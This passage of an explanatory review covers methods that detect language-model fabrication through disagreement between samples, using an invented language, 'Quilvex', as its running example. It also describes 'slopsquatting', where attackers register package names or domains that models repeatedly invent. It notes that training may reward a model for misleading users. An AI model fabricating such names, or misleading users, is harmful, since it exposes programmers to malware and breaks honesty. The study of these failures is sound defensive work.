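Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, an independent critique based on 8,000 replies from an earlier version of the results, argues that the benchmark's grading measures a style of reply as well as the ability to detect nonsense. One question used the invented legal measure "fiduciary intensity". Gemini 2.0 Flash noted that this was not a standard legal term, then defined it anyway and built a scoring system around it. All three judges gave the reply the lowest grade, the same grade a model would get for noticing nothing wrong.

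Orbis also questions Arena's finding that extra reasoning made several families of models worse at rejecting nonsense. Outside the Claude family, reasoning tended to make replies longer, and the grading rules penalise replies in which the answer outweighs the objection, so some of the apparent decline may be due to length. Jung and Gonen found that reasoning models generally fabricated more than the other models they tested, but when they raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss 20B from low to medium, the rate at which it supplied meanings for invented terms fell from 55% to 41%.

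The strict grading has a good defence, which Orbis partly accepts. A user who receives a detailed scoring system for "fiduciary intensity" may well use it, regardless of the reply's first sentence. Similarly, a user can easily skip the warning in reply 6 and go straight to the code. But reply 6 is useful evidence for anyone checking whether the model showed any doubt, and the lowest grade would hide that evidence.

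The criticism affects what the scores mean more than how the models rank. Orbis searched the 3,242 replies with the lowest grade for explicit phrases such as "not a real concept" and found signs of detection in 194 of them, or about 6%. Moving all 194 to the middle grade would raise DeepSeek's average from 0.428 to 0.483 on a scale from 0 to 2, and Anthropic's from 1.352 to 1.364.

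## The view that disagreement between samples reveals fabrication

The graders of BullshitBench know in advance that every question is nonsense, but a user who finds the name Quilvex in an old project file doesn't know whether the language exists and has no manual to check a program against. Some researchers argue that this user can still get evidence about whether it exists by sending the same request again and comparing the replies.

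On this view, the mechanism that makes invented programs differ can also serve as a test. A model that has learned who created Python should name Guido van Rossum in every sample, whatever the wording, but its samples should name different designers for the nonexistent Quilvex. The user can then treat agreement as a sign of knowledge and disagreement as a sign of invention, without knowing the right answer.

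Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, illustrate this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model trained on a lot of text about him gives "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a very low one. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, and the model may well produce a wrong one. "Quilvex was designed by" should work like the John Smith sentence, with many names about equally likely. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers to one question as a sign that the model has no stable belief behind them.

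Disagreement between samples reveals fabrication only if the model repeats learned facts across answers but invents different details each time. If learned facts vary, users get false alarms about real languages, and if invented details stay the same, fabrications go undetected.

### Checking each sentence against other samples

Manakul and colleagues turned the argument into a detector that needs only the text of the replies. They had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about real people. They chose subjects with long Wikipedia articles to avoid very obscure ones. For each subject, they generated one main passage at temperature zero and 20 more at temperature 1. Human annotators judged only 27% of the 1,908 sentences in the main passages to be accurate.

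To score a sentence, the detector compares it with each of the 20 extra samples. Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of comparing them, and the best was to ask ChatGPT, one sample at a time, whether the sample supports the sentence. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The sentence's score is the average of these values, and a high score marks a likely fabrication.

The same procedure works on the ten constructed replies about Quilvex. Reply 2 implies that a Quilvex function starts with `def`. Of the other nine replies, only reply 8 supports this. The other eight get a "no" verdict, so the claim scores 8/9, or about 0.89, but three of those eight are refusals that contain nothing about syntax.

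Manakul and colleagues measured success by the area under a precision-recall curve, which tracks the share of flagged sentences that contain errors as the detector flags more. Flagging at random would score 73, because 73% of the sentences contained errors. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4, while the best score from GPT-3's own token probabilities was 87.5. For whole passages, SelfCheckGPT's scores correlated with human scores at 0.78, compared with 0.58 for the probabilities.

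Isolated inventions were harder to find. Manakul and colleagues ran a test that looked only for completely wrong sentences in passages that were not entirely wrong. SelfCheckGPT scored 53, and random flagging scored 30. The test excluded 32 passages in which GPT-3 had made up everything. These passages are the most like a Quilvex program, but the published scores either combine them with the other passages or exclude them.

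In one side experiment, probabilities from a different model, LLaMA, were a poor substitute for GPT-3's own, correlating at most 0.36 with the human scores. One model's probabilities evidently reveal little about what another has learned, so the extra samples should come from the model that wrote the reply. The number of samples mattered less. In a second experiment, four samples gave a correlation of 0.76, nearly as good as 20.

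Manakul and colleagues also replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the subject's real Wikipedia article. The correlation rose from 0.78 to 0.86, but the score for finding false sentences barely changed, at 93.6. Twenty replies from a model that was mostly wrong were almost as useful for finding false sentences as a short reliable text. This result favours the method, and it matters most for something like Quilvex, which has no Wikipedia article to compare with.

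### Asking who wrote a paper that may not exist

The people in those passages were real. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) applied the same reasoning to things that may not exist, which makes it the closest precedent for Quilvex.

The researchers asked six models to list existing books and articles on 200 topics in computer science, five per topic, for a total of 1,000 titles from each model. They counted a title as fabricated if a Bing search for the exact title found nothing. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with Bing on at least 99. By this measure, GPT-4 fabricated 47% of its titles, ChatGPT 60% and GPT-3 74%. Three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 fabricated between 66% and 77%.

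For every title, Agrawal and colleagues then asked the same model three times who the authors were, at temperature 1 and in separate sessions. They compare this to detectives questioning witnesses separately and asking what the suspect was holding, rather than whether it was a gun. Two witnesses who saw nothing can easily both say it was a gun when asked, but they will rarely invent the same object. Similarly, a model can easily repeat that a paper exists, but should be less likely to make up the same list of authors twice.

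In one illustration, two replies give different authors for "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". One names Mark Braverman, Ankit Garg, Denis Pankratov and Omri Weinstein, and the other names Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai. The model then rates the overlap between the two lists, here 0%. The title's score is the average overlap across the three pairs of replies. A reply without a list of authors counts as zero overlap, so a refusal makes a title look more suspect.

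Agrawal and colleagues report the results as an AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random fabricated title as more suspect than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For GPT-4, asking about authors scored 0.878 and asking whether the title existed scored 0.887. Asking about authors did better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2. Neither question worked well for GPT-3 or the two smaller Llama models. Combining the two gave the best result for every model, which suggests that they catch partly different fabrications.

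The study also lists the scores of 60 randomly chosen titles from GPT-4 and 60 from ChatGPT, half of them fabricated according to Bing. Counting these scores shows how reliably agreement indicates that a title is real and disagreement that it is fabricated.

| Titles | No agreement on authors | Some agreement | Full agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 30 fabricated | 26 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4, 30 real | 2 | 9 | 19 |
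| ChatGPT, 30 fabricated | 23 | 6 | 1 |
| ChatGPT, 30 real | 8 | 11 | 11 |

As the theory predicts, most fabricated titles got different authors every time, but so did some real ones. Of the 31 ChatGPT titles with no agreement, eight were real, including *Advanced Logic Synthesis* and *Handbook of Imaging Materials*. ChatGPT could produce these titles but not their authors. Disagreement therefore shows that the model lacks the information, which can be true of a real work as well as an invented one. Full agreement was the more reliable signal in these small samples, since 30 of the 32 titles that had it were real.

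The invented books on which the answers agreed had familiar names. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and all three replies credited it to Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The models in the study made up the titles themselves, often by merging real ones. A bare name such as Quilvex, which a person coined, offers fewer such clues. Answers about it might vary more than answers about the invented books did, although nobody has tested this.

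The approach is easy to apply to a programming language. The user could ask in separate sessions who designed Quilvex, in what year, and what file extension it uses. Agrawal and colleagues suggest similar questions, such as asking for a paper's year or for the "notable, distinguishing details" of other things. They concede that searching a publication index is better if the only goal is to catch false references, but they were interested in cases where no index exists.

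### Counting meanings instead of wordings

Lists of names are fairly easy to compare. Ordinary sentences are harder, because a model can express one answer in many ways. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) dealt with this in *Semantic Uncertainty* by measuring how much the meanings of a model's answers vary, a measure they called semantic entropy.

Entropy measures how widely probability is spread, from zero when one outcome is certain to higher values as more outcomes become likely. Kuhn and colleagues describe a model that answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" 50% of the time, "Rome" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. The entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy of the wordings is still 0.94, although the model now gives the right city 90% of the time. Grouping the two Paris answers lowers the entropy to 0.33.

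The method has three steps. The user first samples several answers to the same question. A program then sorts them into groups, putting two answers together only if each implies the other. A language model makes that judgement, and it takes the question into account, so that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" end up together. Finally, the program computes

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c),

where the sum runs over the groups c, and p(c) is the probability of getting an answer from that group.

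The full version of the method estimates p(c) by adding up the probabilities that the model assigned to the sampled answers in each group, then rescaling the totals to sum to one. Many commercial services don't reveal those probabilities, so Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a version in which p(c) is the share of the samples that fall in the group. They found that it performed about as well.

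The count version is easy to compute by hand. Suppose that ten sampled answers to the question "Who designed Quilvex?" are as follows (the answers are made up for this example).

| Answer | Samples | p(c) | −p(c) ln p(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A university research group | 4 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| A lone hobbyist | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| A games company | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| A bank | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| A telephone company | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

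The last column adds up to an entropy of about 1.42 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Ten answers that all credit Python to Guido van Rossum form one group with p(c) = 1, and since ln 1 is 0, the entropy is 0. If no two of the ten answers agree, the entropy reaches its maximum of ln 10, or about 2.30.

The result depends on how the answers are grouped. If two of the four answers about a research group name one university and two name another, a strict grouping program separates the two pairs, and the entropy rises to about 1.70. Farquhar and colleagues show that this can also happen when the answer is true. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The grouping program treated these as different answers and wrongly flagged a fabrication. Answers that are themselves computer programs are even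 harder to group, because it is unclear what it would mean for one program to imply another.

Taking only a few samples can also miss disagreement. If a model gives its most common answer 80% of the time, three samples will all give that answer about half the time (0.8³ is 0.51), and ten samples will do so about 11% of the time. An entropy of zero is therefore weaker evidence of consistency after three samples than after ten.

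### The original results

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on four models from Meta's OPT family, the largest of which had 30 billion parameters. They asked trivia questions, which the models had to answer from memory, and questions about a passage in the prompt. With ten samples per question, the AUROC for spotting wrong answers was 0.83 on the trivia and 0.77 on the passage questions. When the largest model got a trivia question wrong, its ten answers had 3.89 different meanings on average, compared with 1.89 when it got the question right. Counting the meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79 on the trivia, so most of the signal comes from the number of different meanings.

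Results on the trivia questions were best at a temperature of 0.5. Higher temperatures exposed more of the model's uncertainty but made its answers less accurate.

In the much broader 2024 study, published in *Nature*, Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school arithmetic. They sampled ten answers to each question at temperature 1, and one more at 0.1, which they treated as the model's best answer and marked right or wrong. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790. Three alternatives scored about 0.69 to 0.70: entropy computed on the answers' wording, a method that shows the model its own answers and asks whether one is true, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activity.

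An AUROC of 0.79 means that the method rates a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one about four times in five. This is useful for deciding which answers to check first, but a user would not want to rely on it for a single important question.

In one published example, a researcher asks Llama 2 what the protein STARD10 does. Different replies describe it as controlling cell growth, organising the cell's internal skeleton, regulating the exchange of genetic material, or helping to break down fats. STARD10 actually carries fats between membranes. The method correctly flags the answers, but STARD10 is real. High entropy means that the model can't reliably answer the question, and the user has to find out in some other way whether an answer exists.

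The main difference between the *Nature* results and the Quilvex case is that the study's questions had correct answers. For one question set, Farquhar and colleagues deliberately used an older edition without unanswerable questions. They reasoned that those questions, though written to induce mistakes, do not in practice produce arbitrary answers. That remark counts slightly against extending the results to Quilvex, but the unanswerable questions asked for information missing from a passage, which is a different problem from asking about a language that doesn't exist.

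A separate test used text closer in length to a typical chatbot reply. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, and Farquhar and colleagues extracted 150 factual claims from them. The method can't compare whole paragraphs, because one sample may begin with the person's family and another with their career, and the two would count as disagreeing. So a program turned each claim into questions the claim might answer, sampled three new answers to each question, and computed the entropy of these answers together with the original claim. This did better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true, and better than asking it after showing it several alternative answers.

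The same steps could apply to a Quilvex program. "Which keyword opens a function in Quilvex?" and "How does Quilvex mark the end of a block?" have short answers that software can group, even if the code they came from is hard to compare.

Repeated sampling multiplies the compute needed for an answer. Yarin Gal, senior author on the *Nature* study, argues in a University of Oxford announcement that a single answer takes little compute and reliability is the bottleneck, so the extra compute is worth using where reliability matters. This is reasonable for a medical question but less so for every line of a long program.

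Later comparisons have been less favourable. With five samples per question, *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs on question answering of only 0.59 to 0.66 for semantic entropy and 0.63 to 0.74 for a version of SelfCheckGPT. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) found that on very small models, semantic entropy rated correct answers as more suspect than wrong ones.

### Arbitrary errors and systematic ones

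Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect only what they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details, such as the random numbers used in sampling. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right mutation of a protein, G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D. On their group's blog, OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) criticizes the use of "hallucination" for almost every kind of error, since different errors may have different causes.

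Disagreement between samples does not reveal errors that a model makes consistently. A model may repeat an error because it learned a common misconception from its training data, because it reasons badly in the same way every time, or because its training rewarded it for misleading users. Sebastian Farquhar said of one method based on such disagreement, in a statement from the University of Oxford (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

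This limit does not settle whether entropy would reveal fabrication about Quilvex. Everything a model writes about Quilvex's grammar is ungrounded, but it may or may not be arbitrary. If different samples open with `def`, `fn` and `(define`, they are confabulations in Farquhar's sense. If the model falls back on Python every time, its programs are just as baseless, but they come from a systematic habit and the entropy will be near zero.

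Confabulations are arbitrary by definition, so it is unsurprising that disagreement detects them. The method's practical value depends on how many fabrications are confabulations. Farquhar and colleagues argue that the share is large, because semantic entropy beat a trained classifier that could in principle spot any kind of error, including consistent ones. The inference is fair for the models and questions they tested, though a better classifier might have won. It does not directly cover invented things. For those, the share could be higher, because there is no misconception about Quilvex for a model to learn, or lower, because a model may give the same habitual answer each time.

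### When agreement tracks accuracy

The methods described so far use disagreement to rank answers from more to less suspect. A stronger claim is that agreement can be read as a probability, so that answers that appear in 70% of samples are right 70% of the time. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) call this property semantic calibration and offer a theory of when models should have it. The theory also helps explain why sampling works.

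The theory concerns pretraining and, like Kalai and colleagues' argument, relies on simple adjustments that would improve a model's fit to its data. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on some group of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the 70% to 60% on those questions would improve the fit, cutting the average loss (the penalty that training is designed to reduce) from 0.696 to 0.673 if all other answers are counted as one. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would improve the fit.

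Nakkiran and colleagues then assume that pretraining finds the improvements that are easy for a model to learn. For this adjustment to be easy, the model must have some internal estimate, before it writes the first token, of how likely it is to give each answer, because that token already makes some answers more likely than others. This estimate doesn't require identifying the correct answer. They have only partial proofs for these steps and describe the whole mechanism as a conjecture.

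The conjecture leads to different predictions for different kinds of model. Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, two sets of mathematical questions and two sets of factual questions. They drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1.

| Model | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (pretraining only), short answers | Agreement should match accuracy | Nearly all well calibrated, including very small models |
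| Instruction-tuned model | No guarantee after training that rewards preferred answers | Many overconfident: samples agree more often than they are right |
| Model that reasons step by step first | Likely to fail when the answer only emerges from the reasoning | Poorly calibrated on mathematics, in both directions |

A comparison of three related models suggests that the type of training is the cause. The base version of Mistral 7B was well calibrated, and so was a version that developers had tuned to imitate good answers, using the same kind of loss as pretraining. A version trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers was much less well calibrated.

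Step-by-step reasoning can make samples disagree even when the model is nearly always right. On school arithmetic, base models that reasoned before answering gave a range of final answers, but the most common one was almost always correct. A user who took this disagreement as a sign of fabrication would have been wrong about most of those questions. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on school arithmetic, but they were overconfident on harder problems.

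These findings matter for Quilvex because the chatbots people use are instruction-tuned, and many reason before they answer. Because these models are overconfident, their samples may agree on an invention more often than a base model's would. Disagreement can still be useful to a detector that only ranks answers. For example, an overconfident model's samples might show 80% agreement on wrong answers and 95% on right ones, which is enough of a difference to separate them. The models in the *Nature* study were also instruction-tuned, and semantic entropy distinguished their wrong answers from right ones fairly well. The method fails when post-training pushes agreement so close to 100% that right and wrong answers look the same.

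Even a base model's calibration may not extend to invented languages, because the theory covers only questions like those in the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues would not, for instance, expect it to hold for questions based on common misconceptions, where human error has shaped the training text.

Questions about nonexistent things could make a model miscalibrated in another way. Suppose a base model, asked about obscure but real languages, gives Python-like syntax as its answer in 40% of samples, and 40% of those languages have it, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Now suppose half the languages in the test are invented and, as Jung and Gonen's results suggest, the model responds to them much as it does to rare real ones. It will still give that answer 40% of the time, but the answer will be right only 20% of the time. Pretraining would do little to correct this mismatch, because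 the training data contain few requests about languages that do not exist.

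## The view that fabricated answers often agree

Critics of sampling see a model's habits as the method's main weakness. A model that gives Python-like syntax in 40% of its answers about unfamiliar languages will do so whether or not the languages exist. Repeating a request shows how strongly the model prefers one answer, but a strong preference can come from a common naming pattern or a default programming language as well as from knowledge, and the replies look equally consistent in each case.

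Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. When all the samples agree,

odds that the thing is real = odds before sampling × P(agreement | real) / P(agreement | invented).

Agreement between repeated answers is strong evidence that a thing is real if answers about invented things almost never agree. If answers about invented things agree half the time, agreement can at most double the odds that the thing is real, however reliably the model repeats true facts. Researchers can measure how often fabricated answers agree.

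### How a habit can settle an answer

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes one way a model's habit can override what a question requires. A user says that the car wash is 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive there. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. Hu and colleagues think this happens because training text often links short distances with walking.

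In their model, a prompt activates two competing associations, and the ratio of wrong answers to right ones is at least the ratio of the associations' frequencies in the training data. If the association with walking is 20 times as common, the language model will recommend walking at least 20 times as often as driving, and ten samples will all recommend walking at least 61% of the time. This depends on the strong assumption that nothing else in the prompt shifts the balance between the two associations. Hu and colleagues put 500 everyday questions of this kind to four commercial models and found error rates from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek, so models often use the rest of the prompt.

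The theory predicts this kind of error only where training has created a dominant association. The name Quilvex has none, but the request "write a function that reverses a list" probably has a strong one with Python. That association could therefore determine the answer even though the model has never encountered Quilvex.

### Invented package names that come back

The best evidence that invented names recur comes from the package experiment that Help Net Security reported. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. They worked out which packages each sample needed, partly by asking the model that wrote it, and looked up the names in the two languages' public registries. Of the 2.23 million packages named, 440,445 did not exist. These had 205,474 different names among them, so each invented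 name appeared about twice on average.

Spracklen and colleagues ran the repetition test on four of the models, using only Python. They randomly picked 500 prompts that had led to an invented package, ran each one ten more times, and counted how often the same invented name came back.

| Times the invented name returned in ten reruns | Share of names |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| One | about 3% |
| Two to nine | about 15% |
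| Ten | 43% |

Most invented names returned in either all ten reruns or none. If each name had a 50% chance of returning in each rerun, only about 0.1% would return all ten times, and another 0.1% would never return. There therefore seem to be two kinds of invention: those that arise by chance during sampling, which disagreement can expose, and those that are as stable as a memorised fact.

In the formula above, the 43% limits how much a user can learn from agreement. Even if the model repeated real package names every time, ten matches out of ten would multiply the odds that a package exists by at most 1/0.43, or about 2.3. Someone who initially thought a name was equally likely to be real or invented could then be at most 70% confident that it was real.

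The 39% of invented names that did not return support sampling less than they seem to, because they don't show that the model made up something different each time. It may have invented another name, or it may have recommended a real package. If the request had no real answer, the model would have had to make up something different or refuse.

Most of these inventions persist without random sampling. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared ordinary sampling with always taking the likeliest token. Averaged over its models, the share of Python packages that did not exist fell only from 24.7% to 19.3%, so the models' likeliest tokens account for about four-fifths of the problem.

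*WildCode Revisited* (2025) appears to contradict this. It tested newer models on programming prompts from real chatbot conversations and found that they tended to make one-off mistakes instead of converging on the same nonexistent package. But it counted names across different prompts, so a name that one prompt produced every time and no other prompt produced would look like a one-off.

These results apply more directly to short questions about Quilvex than to whole programs. A package name is a single short answer, often made from familiar parts, for a real task in a real language. Two Quilvex programs can differ even if the model strongly tends to produce the same forms for most of the syntax. But if the user asks only which keyword opens a function, a strong tendency toward one keyword is enough to make all ten answers agree.

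### Registering a name before anyone asks for it

Because fabricated package names recur, an attacker can also prepare in advance. The attacker sends a model many ordinary programming requests, collects the package names it suggests, and publishes malicious code under one that nobody has registered. When a programmer later sends the model a similar request, the model may suggest the same name, and the installation command will now install the attacker's code. OpenSSF (2026), a foundation concerned with the security of open-source software, calls this slopsquatting.

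An invented name is useful to the attacker only if the model repeats it, and one that the model repeats every time could reach everyone who sends the request. Attackers therefore have a reason to choose the names on which samples agree, and a disagreement detector would miss those names.

The security researcher Bar Lanyado showed that people install packages that models invent. According to Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Lanyado put 2,500 programming questions to several models and noticed that `huggingface-cli` kept appearing in the answers instead of the correct name, `huggingface[cli]`. Lanyado published a harmless package under the invented name, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated copying inflates download counts, so the number of people misled was probably smaller.

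Newer models still invent some of the same package names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeated the package study with nearly 200,000 replies from five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. It found 104 nonexistent names that all five models produced. At least 23 of the names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware. The models may have learned some of these names from text about the malicious packages, so this does not prove that attackers used a model to find them. The study also tested whether publishing a list of invented names led people to register them sooner, and detected no effect.

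The same attack works with web addresses. SC Media's *Attackers exploit AI-hallucinated web domains through 'phantom squatting'* (2026) reports that Unit 42, a team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that different models often invent the same domains. In two cases, attackers had registered invented domains that resembled those of a bank and a national postal service. Kovacs's *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers used hallucinated names to run their own code through popular AI assistants.

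### Thirteen models and a made-up religion

If different models invent the same things, the cause is unlikely to be a quirk of one model. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Shared Imagination*, using questions that have no true answer. They asked 13 models from four families to write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts in 17 academic subjects and to mark one of the four options as correct. One question was which celestial event heralds the return of the Enlightened Sage Paulasha in the Zorban faith, and the options included a blue comet and an eclipse of twin moons. Other models then answered the questions in new sessions, with the options shuffled.

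When the models answered, they chose the intended option 54% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. In another version of the test, the question writer first wrote a textbook-style paragraph about its invented concept and based the question on it. The answering models never saw the paragraph, but they chose the intended option 86% of the time. Three AI researchers who tried 340 of the questions did much worse than the models.

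Some of this agreement comes from habits in writing test questions. For most question writers, the intended answer to the questions based on a paragraph was the longest of the four options more than half the time. Always choosing the longest option would still score well below 86%, so the models must also have used other clues. Zhou and colleagues found no simple rule that explained the scores.

A request for Quilvex code does not come with four options, and a follow-up test by Zhou and colleagues suggests that most of the agreement on direct questions disappears without a list of options to compare. They showed four open models only the question and measured the probability each model assigned to each option as a free-text reply. For direct questions, the most probable option was the intended one only 32% to 34% of the time. Mistral 7B, for example, scored 33% on these and 56% on questions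 based on a paragraph.

Even this test is easier than free-form writing, because the model only has to pick the intended answer from four options. Two models writing Quilvex programs would have to invent the same syntax without any options to choose from. The questions also contain many more clues than a bare name does. Zhou and colleagues found that models gave the intended answer more often when questions were longer, and that when a model wrote five questions in a row, the later ones were answered as intended more often than the earlier ones. *Shared Imagination* is therefore good evidence that models complete a detailed fiction in similar ways, but only weak evidence that they would invent the same fiction from a name alone.

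Zhou and colleagues' tests do, however, suggest wording follow-up questions without a list of possible answers. "Does Quilvex mark blocks with braces, indentation, `end` or parentheses?" is multiple-choice, like the questions in those tests, so even answers invented independently may agree. "How does Quilvex mark the end of a block?" lists no options.

### Whether post-training makes inventions more alike

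Post-training might make a model's inventions more uniform, because it rewards some kinds of answer over others, but the evidence for this is indirect. Nakkiran and colleagues found that samples from many instruction-tuned models agree with each other more often than they are right, though the questions were about real things. Zhou and colleagues gave the made-up questions to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the two versions of each model chose the intended answer about equally often. Most older models, including one with 20 billion parameters, did little better than chance. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the shared answers come from the pretraining data.

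These findings are compatible because Zhou and colleagues looked only at each model's most probable answer. Post-training could raise the probability of that answer from 50% to 90% without changing their result, but ten samples would then agree far more often, as they do at a lower temperature. A direct test would be to sample the base and tuned versions of one model repeatedly on the same invented names.

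### Wrong answers that repeat

Package names are a special case, but *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan et al., 2026) examined how often ordinary factual errors repeat. It tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of general-knowledge questions, drawing three answers per question and keeping only the questions on which all three were wrong. It called an error a "ghost" if at least two of the three answers matched, and "flickering" otherwise.

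One model answered baseball three times when asked what sport Masahito Noto plays, but Noto is a footballer. Baseball is very popular in Japan, so the answer may have been a guess based on his name. The same model gave three different answers when asked who composed "The Mission": "various", James Horner and The Doors. The correct answer is Ennio Morricone.

Repeated errors made up between 16% and 77% of all errors, depending on the model and the question set. Disagreement between answers was useless for finding them, with an AUROC of 0.34 to 0.55. An AUROC below 0.5 means the wrong answers tended to be more consistent than the right ones. For errors that varied between answers, the AUROC was 0.80 to 0.96.

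Darshan and colleagues point out that the contrast between these scores is partly circular. The repeated errors are by definition the ones with less disagreement, so a detector that measures disagreement is bound to do worse on them. Among three answers, no pairs disagree if all three match, two pairs disagree if only two match, and all three pairs disagree if every answer is different. The statistic that defines the groups and the one that measures disagreement had correlations between −0.94 and −1.00.

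Darshan and colleagues tried to avoid this circularity in several ways. They kept the two groups fixed and measured how much the full replies differed in wording and in meaning, without using the extracted answers. The varied errors were still easier to detect for every model and question set, but the gap in AUROC shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.08–0.29. These measures still compare the same three replies, so they are not fully independent of the grouping.

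A better check used 18 replies per question from one model, LLaDA. It sorted errors into groups using nine of the replies and calculated the detector's score from the other nine. The gap remained on two of the question sets and nearly disappeared on the third. Darshan and colleagues also built a detector that scores one reply at a time. LLaDA and another of the models, Dream, are diffusion models, which fill in a whole answer over many steps instead of writing from left to right. The detector used the model's confidence during those steps. It detected repeated errors with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.79. These were harder to detect than varied errors on all three question sets for LLaDA, but the difference was statistically clear on only one for Dream.

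The circularity does not affect the share of errors that repeat, which matters more for the dispute about sampling. But that share depends heavily on what counts as the same answer. Darshan and colleagues first matched answers by shared words, then tried a stricter rule that two answers match only if each implies the other.

| Model | Repeated errors, matching by words | Repeated errors, matching by meaning |
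|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 65–77% | 20–44% |
| Dream 7B | 16–30% | 7–20% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59–77% | 23–42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62–67% | 37–56% |

The strict rule probably separates some answers that a person would count as the same, as happened in the BSkyB example. The looser rule has problems too. One published example of a repeated error is Llama's answer to a question about the religion of St George's Cathedral. All three times, it replied that there are several such cathedrals and that it couldn't tell which one the question meant. Counting this reasonable reply as a repeated fabrication makes the problem look worse than it is.

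All these questions concern real things and have right answers. A model that knows a little about Noto, or about Japanese athletes in general, can base a consistent guess on that knowledge. It has less to base a guess on for Quilvex, so fabrications about Quilvex may repeat less often. But Darshan and colleagues tested whether repeated errors were linked to how well known the subject was and found no evidence that they were, so the cause of the repetition is still unclear.

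### Weak scores for semantic entropy

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, measured how often, when a model gets a question wrong, all its sampled answers have the same meaning, which leaves semantic entropy at zero. They drew at least ten samples per question on seven tests, ranging from trivia to reading amounts off handwritten cheques. The share of errors where all the samples agreed ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on summaries of financial texts. For GPT-5.4, semantic entropy had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.62.

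The 99% partly reflects how the software grouped the answers. It put two answers together if their numerical representations were similar enough, which may be true of two financial summaries that differ in only one figure. When Pawar and colleagues scored the degree of similarity instead of grouping the answers, GPT-5.4's AUROC on the financial summaries rose from 0.49 to 0.75, so the samples had evidently differed in a useful way that the grouping hid. The same problem could affect Quilvex programs, since two programs that differ only in `fn` and `func` are very similar as text but describe different languages.

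*BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly low figures for an older model, Mistral 7B. Across seven question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.60 and a version of SelfCheckGPT had 0.58. A classifier that combined 31 signals reached 0.81, but only 0.54 to 0.75 within single question sets. The sets' error rates ranged from 27% to 85%, so some of the classifier's overall score may have come from recognising which set a question belonged to.

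One of its worst results, 0.56, was on a set that includes unanswerable questions. Bera and colleagues explain that Mistral gave made-up answers to these consistently and showed no sign of uncertainty. These questions are closer to the Quilvex case than ordinary trivia is, because the model should have declined to answer them. But they ask about a passage of text, so every sample has the same material to build an answer from.

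Disagreement can also be a weaker sign of fabrication in the later parts of a long answer. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) examined runs of consecutive false claims in long replies from four small Qwen3 models. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for the later claims in a run than for the first, although the later claims were almost four times as numerous. This fits the earlier account of how a Quilvex program takes shape. If a user gives the model the first half of a program and samples only the second half, the samples may agree simply because they share the same beginning, so each sample should start from the request alone.

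### Adding token probabilities

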